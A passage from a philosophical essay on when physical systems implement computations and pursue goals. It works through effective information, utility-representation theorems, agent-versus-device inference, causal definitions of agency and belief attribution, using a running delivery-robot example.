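Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that computational organisation does. They don't claim to know which kinds of organisation matter for consciousness. They set two conditions that any candidate must meet:

1. It must remain the same if we rename the system's variables and states without changing how the system behaves. A triangle keeps its angles when we rotate the axes, for example, but which side of a coin is "heads" depends on a convention.
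2. It must involve several variables that constrain one another, and interventions on those variables must have characteristic effects.

A strip of two metals that bends when it gets warm meets the first condition and responds reliably to interventions. But a simple description of it has only one variable, so the strip fails the second condition.

Ma and Kanai then separate three kinds of choice that people make when they describe a system as a computer.

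| What we choose | Example | Could the system prove us wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | calling a high voltage 1 or 0 | No |
| Boundary, variables and interventions | including the robot's sensors or leaving them out | Yes, if the effects we predict don't occur |
| Grain, meaning how finely to divide the states | treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same state or as different ones | Yes, once the other choices and a measure are fixed |

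In their view, Searle and Lerchner are right about labels but wrong to extend the point to the choice of variables and grain. Lerchner's melody and stock prices are different labels for the same series of voltages, so they lead to the same predictions about what will happen if we change a voltage. A mistaken choice of variables or grain leads to failed predictions.

One way to find the right grain is to use effective information, a measure associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. We put the system into each of its states equally often and measure how much this tells us about what it does next:

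$$EI = H(\text{average of the next-state distributions}) - \text{average } H(\text{next-state distribution})$$

Suppose a memory cell has four physical conditions. It jumps at random among the first three, but if it is in the fourth it stays there. If we start the cell in each condition equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting condition reduces the average uncertainty to 1.19 bits, because three times out of four we still don't know which of three conditions will follow. The effective information is the difference, about 0.81 bits. If we instead treat the first three conditions as one state and start the cell in each of the two states equally often, it always stays in its starting state, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. The cell's behaviour therefore supports describing it with two states rather than four, whatever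 we call them.

For Shagrir's gate, the same measure gives about 0.99 bits for the full three-range table and 0.81 bits for each of the two groupings. The three-range table scores highest, and AND and OR tie. Ma and Kanai should expect the tie because, by their first condition, computing AND rather than OR isn't a property the gate has by itself.

### A network, a table and a chatbot

Ma and Kanai apply their conditions to a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and repairs damaged copies of them. For example, a network of four nodes, each set to + or −, can store the pattern + + − −. Connections push the first two nodes to agree with each other and to disagree with the last two. If we flip the first node, the other three push it back. If we flip the first three, the network settles into the opposite pattern, − − + +. Renaming the nodes changes none of this, and each node's future depends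 on the others, so the network meets both conditions. Ma and Kanai don't think it is conscious. It lacks, for example, a model of itself, a feature that many theories of consciousness require.

A lookup table that gives the same outputs fails the second condition because it has only a list of answers, with no nodes that repair one another. Ma and Kanai add that interventions on its internal states have no proper effect. This seems too strong for a table like Block's, because moving its place-marker to another branch would affect what it does next. The better objection is that the table has a single place-marker, while the network has parts that constrain one another.

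Their third example is a chatbot that runs on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Its neurons are active only briefly, and it carries information from one moment to the next mostly through stored text, external memory or fixed weights. They say that if the system starts afresh with each session, it lacks the required organisation across sessions, however complex its processing is within one.

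This verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. During a conversation, the text that the chatbot has produced is stored and affects its next activity, which affects the next piece of text. The system contains this loop only if we count the stored text as part of it. Ma and Kanai admit that they have no rule by which a system fixes its own boundary, and that their claims about grain hold only once someone has chosen a sensible boundary. They would say that experiments can show some boundaries to be better than others. But two people could agree about the result of every experiment on the chatbot and still disagree about whether the stored text is part of the system.

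### Labels and causes

I don't think causal organisation depends on an observer just because labels do. Curtis-Trudel borrows a helpful comparison from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, you can't answer until you know whether they mean cards or packs. There may be 52 cards and one pack. But once you know they mean cards, the answer doesn't depend on you, and there were 52 before anyone asked.

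Curtis-Trudel thinks computation works the same way. A system implements a program only relative to a way of labelling it, but there can be good reasons to use one labelling rather than another. Once the labelling is fixed, whether the system implements the program is an ordinary fact. This protects the science of computation from Searle's argument. For example, the robot's engineers can use the labels in the chip's manual and still discover that the chip adds incorrectly.

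Frege's pile of cards can be both 52 cards and one deck without contradiction, but most people think that whether the robot is in pain doesn't depend on how we label its voltages. Functionalists therefore have to base minds on the facts that remain the same under every relabelling, as Ma and Kanai propose. Such facts exist, and Lerchner's argument doesn't show that they are insufficient for consciousness, but Ma and Kanai don't show that they are sufficient. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no sugar, because making sugar requires the right chemistry. Ma and Kanai leave open whether consciousness also depends on chemistry or only on organisation.

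### More than one account

Most of these proposals began as attempts to find the one correct account of implementation. Sprevak has suggested instead that different accounts may be right for different purposes.

This fits the way people talk about the robot. A technician who wants to know why the gripper failed can use Piccinini's account and ask what each part is for. A programmer who wants to know whether the robot worked out the total correctly needs to know which numbers its states represent. Someone who suspects that the mapping, rather than the robot, does the computation can use Aaronson's test. The three may give different answers about the same gate without disagreeing, because they are asking different questions.

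Pluralism means that "what does this system compute?" may be an incomplete question, like "how many are there?" asked about the pile of cards. Some answers are still wrong, since on nearly all of these accounts Searle's wall does not run WordStar.

Computational functionalists can't leave this question unanswered, because the answer affects which systems have minds. Under Horsman's account, a mind could disappear when its user leaves the room, and under Piccinini's, an accidental duplicate of a person's brain might have no mind. An account based only on causal organisation avoids both results but allows Shagrir's machine to have two minds.

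## Can any behaviour be described as maximising utility?

Even if we knew exactly which computation the delivery robot performs, we still wouldn't know whether it pursues goals. Its choice between the ring road and the bridge fitted a table of probabilities and utilities, but a rock's behaviour also fits such a table if we choose the utilities after watching the rock.

### A utility function for a rock

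Call a complete record of what a system does its history, and let h* be the history that actually occurs. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to h* and 0 to everything else:

$$U(h) = 1 \text{ if } h = h^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities may depend on whole histories. Suppose a rock lies in the sun from 12:00 to 12:07. If we assign a utility of 1 to lying there and 0 to rolling away, the rock has maximised its utility. If it had rolled down the hill at 12:03, we could have assigned 1 to that history instead.

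This function covers only what happened, as Putnam's mapping of the rock did, but we can easily extend it. A policy π is a rule that gives a system's action in every situation, including situations that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a reward function, which scores each action a in each situation s, as follows:

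$$R_\pi(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } \pi(s) = a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The utility function assigns 1 to whatever action the robot's policy selects, whether the policy is to brake for dogs or to drive into the canal on Thursdays.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result about goals and beliefs together. For any system that always does the same thing after the same inputs, there is some goal and some set of beliefs about the world for which its behaviour is the only best one. For example, we can say the system believes that any departure from what it does would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would often be a useful way to describe a real agent.

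We can block these constructions by limiting what utilities may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) considers only utility functions over chosen variables, such as the position of a piece of cheese in a maze. Allowing only utilities that depend on the medicine's arrival time excludes the rock, because the rock has no effect on when the medicine arrives.

But someone has to choose the variables. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in the maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just the protein. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness aren't objective, because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. This goes too far, because once we have chosen a model, how well it fits the mouse doesn't depend on us, just as the number of cards in a pile doesn't depend on us once we have decided to count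 cards.

### What the representation theorems prove

Decision theorists have a more serious reason to describe agents as maximising utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises their four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
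- Transitivity: its preferences never go round in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

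We can work out the robot's utilities by assigning 10 to a 20-minute trip and 0 to a 90-minute trip, then offering it a choice between a guaranteed 40-minute trip and a gamble between the other two. If the robot is indifferent when the gamble is fifty-fifty, the 40-minute trip has a utility of 5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive them as well. He started from preferences between acts, where an act gives a consequence for each way the world might be. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a single probability function p, along with a utility function u, such that

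$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_E p(E)\,u(f_E) \ge \sum_E p(E)\,u(g_E)$$

The left side means that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, and $f_E$ is the consequence of f if event E occurs.

Unlike the utility function for the rock, these theorems rule out some behaviour. A robot that prefers the ring road to the bridge, the bridge to the tunnel, and the tunnel to the ring road violates transitivity. But we can make its preferences transitive by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "the tunnel instead of the bridge" and "the tunnel instead of the ring road" count as different outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that coherence tells us little about an agent unless we also limit its possible utility functions.

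Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that these shoppers still maximise utility because they get a special thrill from a large percentage discount. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of someone's utility, it becomes trivial to say that people maximise it.

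### The bank machine and the detective

The theorems show that we can represent someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom as maximising expected utility. They don't show that the person actually does so, since, as Meacham and Weisberg point out, we can also represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller.

They then imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is hit on the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to choose, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Such a split between desire and choice may be impossible, but that is a further claim about minds, which the theorem doesn't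 prove.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raises the different problem that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. We can apply his example to the robot by replacing each probability p with 9p + 1. Its confidence that the bridge is closed rises from 0.6 to 6.4, and its confidence that the bridge is open from 0.4 to 4.6. We also change the rule for combining belief and utility, so that we multiply them as before and then subtract the utility once for each possibility.

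- Ring road: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45
- Bridge: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

These are nine times the original values of 5 and 4, so the robot chooses the same option, here and in every other choice it could face.

This may be only a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper that replies to Zynda, defends this view of his example but describes other cases that are harder to dismiss. Suppose a second robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bridge being open. Compared with the first robot, it cares three times as much about arrival times if the bridge is closed, and half as much if the bridge is open.

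- Ring road: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5
- Bridge: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

The two robots would always make the same choices, even after hearing a traffic report, provided that both revise their probabilities in the standard way. But one thinks the bridge is probably closed and the other thinks it is probably open. Anyone who believes that degrees of belief are real states that help to cause choices should say that the robots differ, even though we can't infer from their preferences which robot has which belief.

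### Dennett's stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we could ascribe beliefs and desires to a system without first finding them inside it. We can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics, which he calls taking the physical stance. We can also take the intentional stance, which means, in his words, "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. We then work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do it.

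This works well for the robot. Someone who knows that it is taking medicine to the clinic and has heard that the bridge is closed can quickly predict that it will take the ring road. A physicist with unlimited time could predict the same journey atom by atom, but might not notice that a robot with a different motor and wheels would go the same way for the same reason.

Dennett thinks these patterns are real, not mere projections. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argues that a pattern in some data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing them point by point. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a real pattern, because "01, five hundred times" is enough to reproduce them. The description can be useful even if it contains some errors. Dennett accepts that two people might find different patterns in someone's behaviour, each with its own errors,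 and that no deeper fact would then settle what the person really believed.

We can describe a rock as maximising a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the rock does. But to write down that function, we first have to write down what the rock does, so the utility description is no shorter than a plain description of the rock's behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives the output for each input directly. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it.

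Each description assigns a probability to the outputs that we observe. We average these probabilities over all the device descriptions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, and do the same for the agent descriptions:

$$M_d(y\mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y\mid x) \qquad M_g(y\mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here d is a device, u is a goal, $\pi_u$ is the behaviour of an agent with that goal, and the w's are the weights. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on "agent" and "device". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

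$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x) = \frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x) + M_d(y\mid x)}$$

They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent tries to reach a particular one of the four balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two averages, so lower is better, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less probable.

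| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heads for magenta, then changes to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
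| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times more probable on the agent description than on the device description. The third path shows that an agent can be quite inefficient and still look like an agent. On the random path, both descriptions do slightly worse than treating all four moves as equally likely, which would score 138.6. The formula still gives "device" a probability of 92% because it compares only those two descriptions.

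The results depend heavily on which agents the test allows. The score of 30.30 for the path that changes direction assumes that agents can switch goals. If they can't, the score is 92.14, and "device" scores better. The four goals don't include avoiding walls, so the triangle that turns at walls could never have counted as an agent that wants to avoid them. They don't include the all-purpose utility function either.

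In the general version of the theory, Orseau and colleagues allow every goal that a computer program can specify, and halve a description's weight for each extra bit of length. These goals include the all-purpose function, but it does little harm because it contains a full description of the behaviour plus an instruction to reward it, which makes it slightly longer than the matching device description. An agent description can get much more weight than a device description only if the goal is shorter to state than the behaviour. The goal is much shorter for the program AlphaGo, where "it wants to win at go" replaces a huge list of numerical parameters. For a thermostat, "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as long as "if the room is below 20 degrees, heat it", and Dennett considered thermostats a borderline case.

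A device description can also contain a planner, a procedure for finding the best actions for a given goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and this description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. This limits how strongly behaviour can favour "agent". To weaken this limit, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But the theory doesn't penalise agents for their planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

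### One policy, many goals

Simplicity therefore gives a sensible answer about rocks, but it is much worse for identifying an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone who knows a person's entire policy π and tries to divide it into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person gets from wants to actions, including all their biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

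At the fork, the robot chooses the ring road. The engineers might say that it values early delivery but overestimates the risk that the bridge is closed, though three other descriptions fit the choice just as well.

| Description | Reward for ring road | Reward for bridge | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its goal perfectly | 1 | 0 | take the action with the highest reward |
| Fails perfectly at the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | take the action with the lowest reward |
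| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | take the ring road, whatever the rewards |

We can extend each of these descriptions to every situation the robot could meet. We can also reverse the engineers' description, so that the reward function favours late delivery and the planner minimises reward. Any reward function fits any policy, because we can choose a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and argue as follows:

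1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does".
3. So all three are close to the simplest pair possible.

Reversing a pair also takes only a short instruction, so the engineers' description and its opposite are about equally simple.

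They also argue that the pair we would call reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each choice is bias and how much is preference. The policy doesn't contain this information, and people disagree about it. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the three contrived pairs about 10,050 each, and the reasonable pair 12,000. A rule that halves a pair's weight for every extra bit would then favour each contrived pair over the reasonable one by a factor of about 2¹⁹⁵⁰.

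Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the contrived pairs, assuming a programming language in which the short instructions really are short, but they only conjecture the claim about the reasonable pair.

### Ways to choose between the pairs

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The pair with no goal runs as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the pairs in the table, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

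Testing predictions is a better way to rule out some of the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know what the robot would do in every situation, but real observers have seen only some of its journeys. A reward function that gives 1 to each recorded action can't be used to predict what the robot will do when the council opens a new road, whereas "it wants to deliver early" can. But the reversed pair makes the same predictions as the original, on new roads as well as old ones.

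Perhaps the reversed pair is just another description of the same robot. If a state reliably leads the robot to deliver early, we ordinarily call that state wanting to deliver early, and putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner doesn't change the robot. Similarly, the wiring of Shagrir's gate doesn't determine which voltage to call 1. This answer is convincing for a robot whose "wants" only guide its choices, but less so for people, who can want something, plan badly, and regret the result.

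Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need to make assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call "normative assumptions". People must already share some of these, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. For example, we might assume that people usually choose what they value more and that their errors are mostly random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, because human errors are often systematic, but they hope that a few weaker assumptions will be enough.

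We could also examine the program that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case her reward function for this hand is the exact opposite. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner, and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but Alice seems to want money if she runs the first and to flatter Bob if she runs the second.

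This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. To know whether it does, we need an account of what gives internal states their content, so we face the same problem as with Shagrir's gate.

### How far the parallel with Putnam goes

Putnam's mapping and the all-purpose utility function both fit a system because we first find out what it does and then write that into the description. A good fit therefore means little if we put no limits on the description.

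However, the usual reply to Putnam's argument doesn't work here. Chalmers excluded Putnam's rock by asking what it would have done if a cloud had covered the sun. $R_\pi$ passes every such test, because the policy already specifies what the system would do under a cloud.

But this construction attributes much less to the rock than Putnam's does. Putnam's rock runs every inputless automaton, however complex, while the all-purpose function gives it only the goal of doing whatever rocks do. To say that the rock wants the clinic to get its medicine, we would also need a planner that ignores what the rock wants. Only the robot can still qualify if we insist on a competent planner and a utility function that depends on when the medicine arrives.

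Strong conditionals also concern a system's internal states, whereas every test based on a policy concerns only what the system does. Suppose one robot estimates the traffic and compares the routes, and another makes exactly the same moves by looking each one up in a giant table like Block's. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives both robots the same probability of being an agent, and we couldn't tell them apart from any record of their journeys, however long.

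## What structure makes a system steer outcomes?

We would have to look inside the two robots to tell which one plans and which one uses a lookup table. A system steers outcomes when it selects actions because of their effects, so that it would act differently if those actions had different effects. Researchers have tried to define this more exactly, but their definitions differ even on whether a thermostat steers outcomes.

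### Ending up in the same place

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The system must do this from many starting points and despite disturbances. We can put the delivery robot down anywhere in town, or block its street, and it will still get the medicine to the clinic.

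A house with a thermostat passes this test because in winter it settles near 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 28. A marble in a bowl also passes, though nobody thinks it chooses its path. Flint suggested a further property, redirectability, meaning that a small change can give the system a new target. We can redirect the thermostat by turning its dial and the robot by changing its delivery address, but we would have to reshape the bowl to redirect the marble.

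Kenton and colleagues object that this doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent. The thermostat, heater and house together bring the temperature to 20 degrees. Changing almost any part, such as by opening a window, affects the final temperature, but a window isn't an agent.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to a preferred state is far too weak a test of agency, since flames and hurricanes can also be stable. They think it matters where the standard of success comes from. A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, so it has something at stake in its own activity. A thermostat's users choose its target temperature, and the thermostat lasts just as long whether or not the house reaches it. On their account, an agent must also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

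The robot fails this test because it doesn't rebuild itself and its purpose comes from the pharmacy. But whether a system steers by a goal seems to be a separate question from who chose the goal. A human courier taking the medicine to the clinic didn't choose the address either, but she still chooses streets that lead there. Her need to eat may explain why she took the job, but it doesn't explain how she finds the clinic.

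### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's decision D affects its position X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U:

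D → X → U

If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can now change the ice or the cheese.

| | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
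| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that always goes right does as well as possible in the original setting, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because an agent would change direction in the second and third rows.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism for each variable. D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be. If changing the ice or the cheese changes the mouse's rule, we draw two more arrows:

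X̃ → D̃, Ũ → D̃

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for example over many trials, so moving the cheese once after the mouse has set off would not be a valid test.

To test whether a thermostat is an agent, we replace its heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

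Whether the robot counts as an agent depends on which effects of its actions we change. If roadworks slow traffic on the bridge, its planner switches to the ring road, so it is an agent in choosing routes. But it is not an agent in turning its wheels. If someone crosses two wires so that the signal for "left" turns the wheels right, it may keep sending the same signals until it hits a wall.

Unlike Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions, this test works even for a single left-or-right choice, where the behaviour is too short to compress, and it excludes the rock in the pipe. But as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out, someone has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms. Suppose the planner and the lookup table both receive a report that the bridge is closed, and both switch to the ring road. Both have adapted if we count the report as news about a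 mechanism, but neither has if we count it as an ordinary input, because each has followed the same rule as before.

The test also gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces this with a score for how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it acts at random. In a simpler version without ice, a mouse that can smell the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time:

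$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because always running away is no more likely to happen by accident than always approaching. A mouse that picks its direction at random scores 0, and a system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

### Reading states as beliefs

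None of these tests requires a system to have beliefs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole situation. It consists of hidden states, sensor readings that give clues about them, actions, and rewards.

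An interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state m a set of probabilities for the hidden states. It has to meet two conditions:

$$\psi(m') = f(\psi(m), a, i) \qquad \omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

In the first, the machine takes action a, receives input i and moves from state m to state m′. The belief we assign to m′ must be the one we get by updating the belief we assigned to m with Bayes' rule, written here as f. In the second, the machine's output ω(m) must be the best action, π*, for someone with the belief we assign to m.

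Suppose the robot's planner receives a radio report about the bridge every ten minutes and outputs a route after each one. It stores a single number, n, which goes up by 1 if the report is "open" and down by 1 if it is "closed". We assume that three reports in four are correct, that the bridge stays open or closed all day, and that open and closed were equally likely in the morning.

| n | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
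|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the bridge is open | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Output | ring road | ring road | ring road | bridge | bridge |

If n is 1 and another "open" report arrives, Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, which is the probability assigned to n = 2. The outputs are also correct for the original utilities of 5 for the ring road and 10 or 0 for the bridge (at n = 0 the two routes are equally good), so the planner passes.

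However, the planner also passes if we assume that nine reports in ten are correct. We then assign 0.9 to n = 1 and about 0.99 to n = 2, and the outputs stay the same. Nothing in the planner determines which numbers are its real degrees of belief. The bridge doesn't have to exist either, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, not true, and treat the hidden states and rewards as part of the interpretation. They therefore call the machine together with a decision problem an agent, not the machine alone.

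Some very simple systems pass. If a thermostat's state records whether the last reading was below 20 degrees, we can interpret the "below" state as certainty that the room is cold. A rock passes because its only possible output is always the best one available. Block's lookup table can also pass, because we can assign each position of its place-marker the belief that Bayes' rule would give for the inputs so far.

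Other systems fail although it seems they should pass. If the planner's memory can't store a number above 2, a third "open" report leaves n unchanged, but Bayes' rule requires the probability to rise to about 0.96. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition excludes approximate reasoning, so it presumably excludes people.

### Acting as if you had failed

McGregor and colleagues study the beliefs and goals we can attribute to a system from its behaviour, without considering its internal states. At least one such attribution fits any given system. They also found something surprising about how the attributed beliefs change over time.

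Suppose the robot's only goal is to get one box of medicine to a patient. It pushes a box through a hatch, and the patient takes it nine times in ten, but the robot can't see whether this happened. It can deliver a second box only by ringing the right bell, which is the front bell if the patient took the first box and the back bell otherwise. The robot should ring the back bell, even though it is probably the wrong one, because the patient needs the second box only if they didn't take the first.

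An observer who sees this might conclude that the robot is certain it failed the first time. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always make this kind of attribution to a system that acts optimally for some goal and beliefs. Its later actions are optimal for the same beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule on what it has sensed and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. We can also describe the robot as updating only on what it has sensed, but then we have to describe its goal so that only the first success counts. We therefore can't infer from its behaviour whether it is certain that it failed.

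They do not yet have a way to rank the attributions that fit. They deliberately take no position on whether thermostats are agents, because a theory of how thermostats resemble agents is useful even if thermostats turn out not to be agents.

### What good choices reveal

A system may need a model of the world to steer well in changing conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that makes the best choice both in its normal environment and after any mixture of local changes to it. They prove that, for almost all decision problems that meet two assumptions, we can use these choices to work out the causes of everything that affects the agent's utility, along with the probabilities.

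The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose we know the robot's utilities but not p, the probability it assigns to the bridge being open. We tell it that we will leave the bridge alone with probability q and otherwise hold it open. The probability that the bridge is open is then

$$qp + (1 - q)$$

The robot should take the bridge whenever the probability that it is open, qp + (1 − q), is above one half. When q is 0, the bridge is certain to be open, so the robot takes it. We then raise q until the robot switches to the ring road. If it switches at q = 5/6, then 5p/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, so p is 0.4. This method works only if different conditions call for different choices, because if one road were always best, we could not infer p from the robot's choices.

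No real robot chooses perfectly after every possible change, but Richens and Everitt also proved a version of their result for agents that choose slightly less well than that. In 2025, Richens and others proved a related result about agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals in a single environment.

The thermostat can't meet the condition, because it responds wrongly when we swap the heater for a cooler. But a giant lookup table could meet it if its entries covered every change. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. It doesn't show that any part of the agent works as one. As Geiger and colleagues noted, such theorems don't limit how contrived the mapping may be.

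### Ku's decision algorithm

June Ku has proposed a way to derive what a person ought to value from the physical states of their brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the proposal, which combines Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance. Ku wants to specify a goal for AI based on human values, and assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

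Ku first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This is an abstract machine whose states consist of degrees of belief and preferences, with rules for how they change and produce choices. An implementation function f translates brain states into states of the algorithm. We can let the brain run for a step and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm for a step, and the results must match:

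$$f(\text{next brain state}) = \text{next}(f(\text{brain state}))$$

As on Chalmers's account, this must hold for every possible input. More than one algorithm may qualify, so Ku chooses the one that does best by four standards:

- It gives a short description of how the brain's states change.
- Its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.
- Its choices serve its preferences, including its preferences about what to value.
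- It explains as much of the brain as possible.

The fourth standard excludes an algorithm that describes only the knee reflex, however neatly it does so.

If the robot's chip multiplies probabilities by utilities, Ku's method should find that the robot wants to deliver early. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed description, in which the robot wants to be late and always picks the worst action, is nearly as short but fails the third standard. So Ku avoids their problem by assuming that agents are fairly rational, which is the kind of assumption they said we would need. But this assumption may make people seem more rational than they are. Suppose a woman drives to the bridge out of habit, although she knows it is closed. The third standard favours the explanation that she enjoys the drive. Details of her brain may count against this, but we would still have to decide how much rationality to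 give up for a closer match to those details.

Ku next assigns content to the algorithm's states. The simplest states refer only to sensory inputs. More complex states combine these references using logic and causation, as in "whatever is causing these two inputs". For example, a variable in the robot refers to the bridge if the robot treats that variable as the common cause of a radio report and a line of stopped cars, and if this interpretation explains the robot better than one that refers only to inputs.

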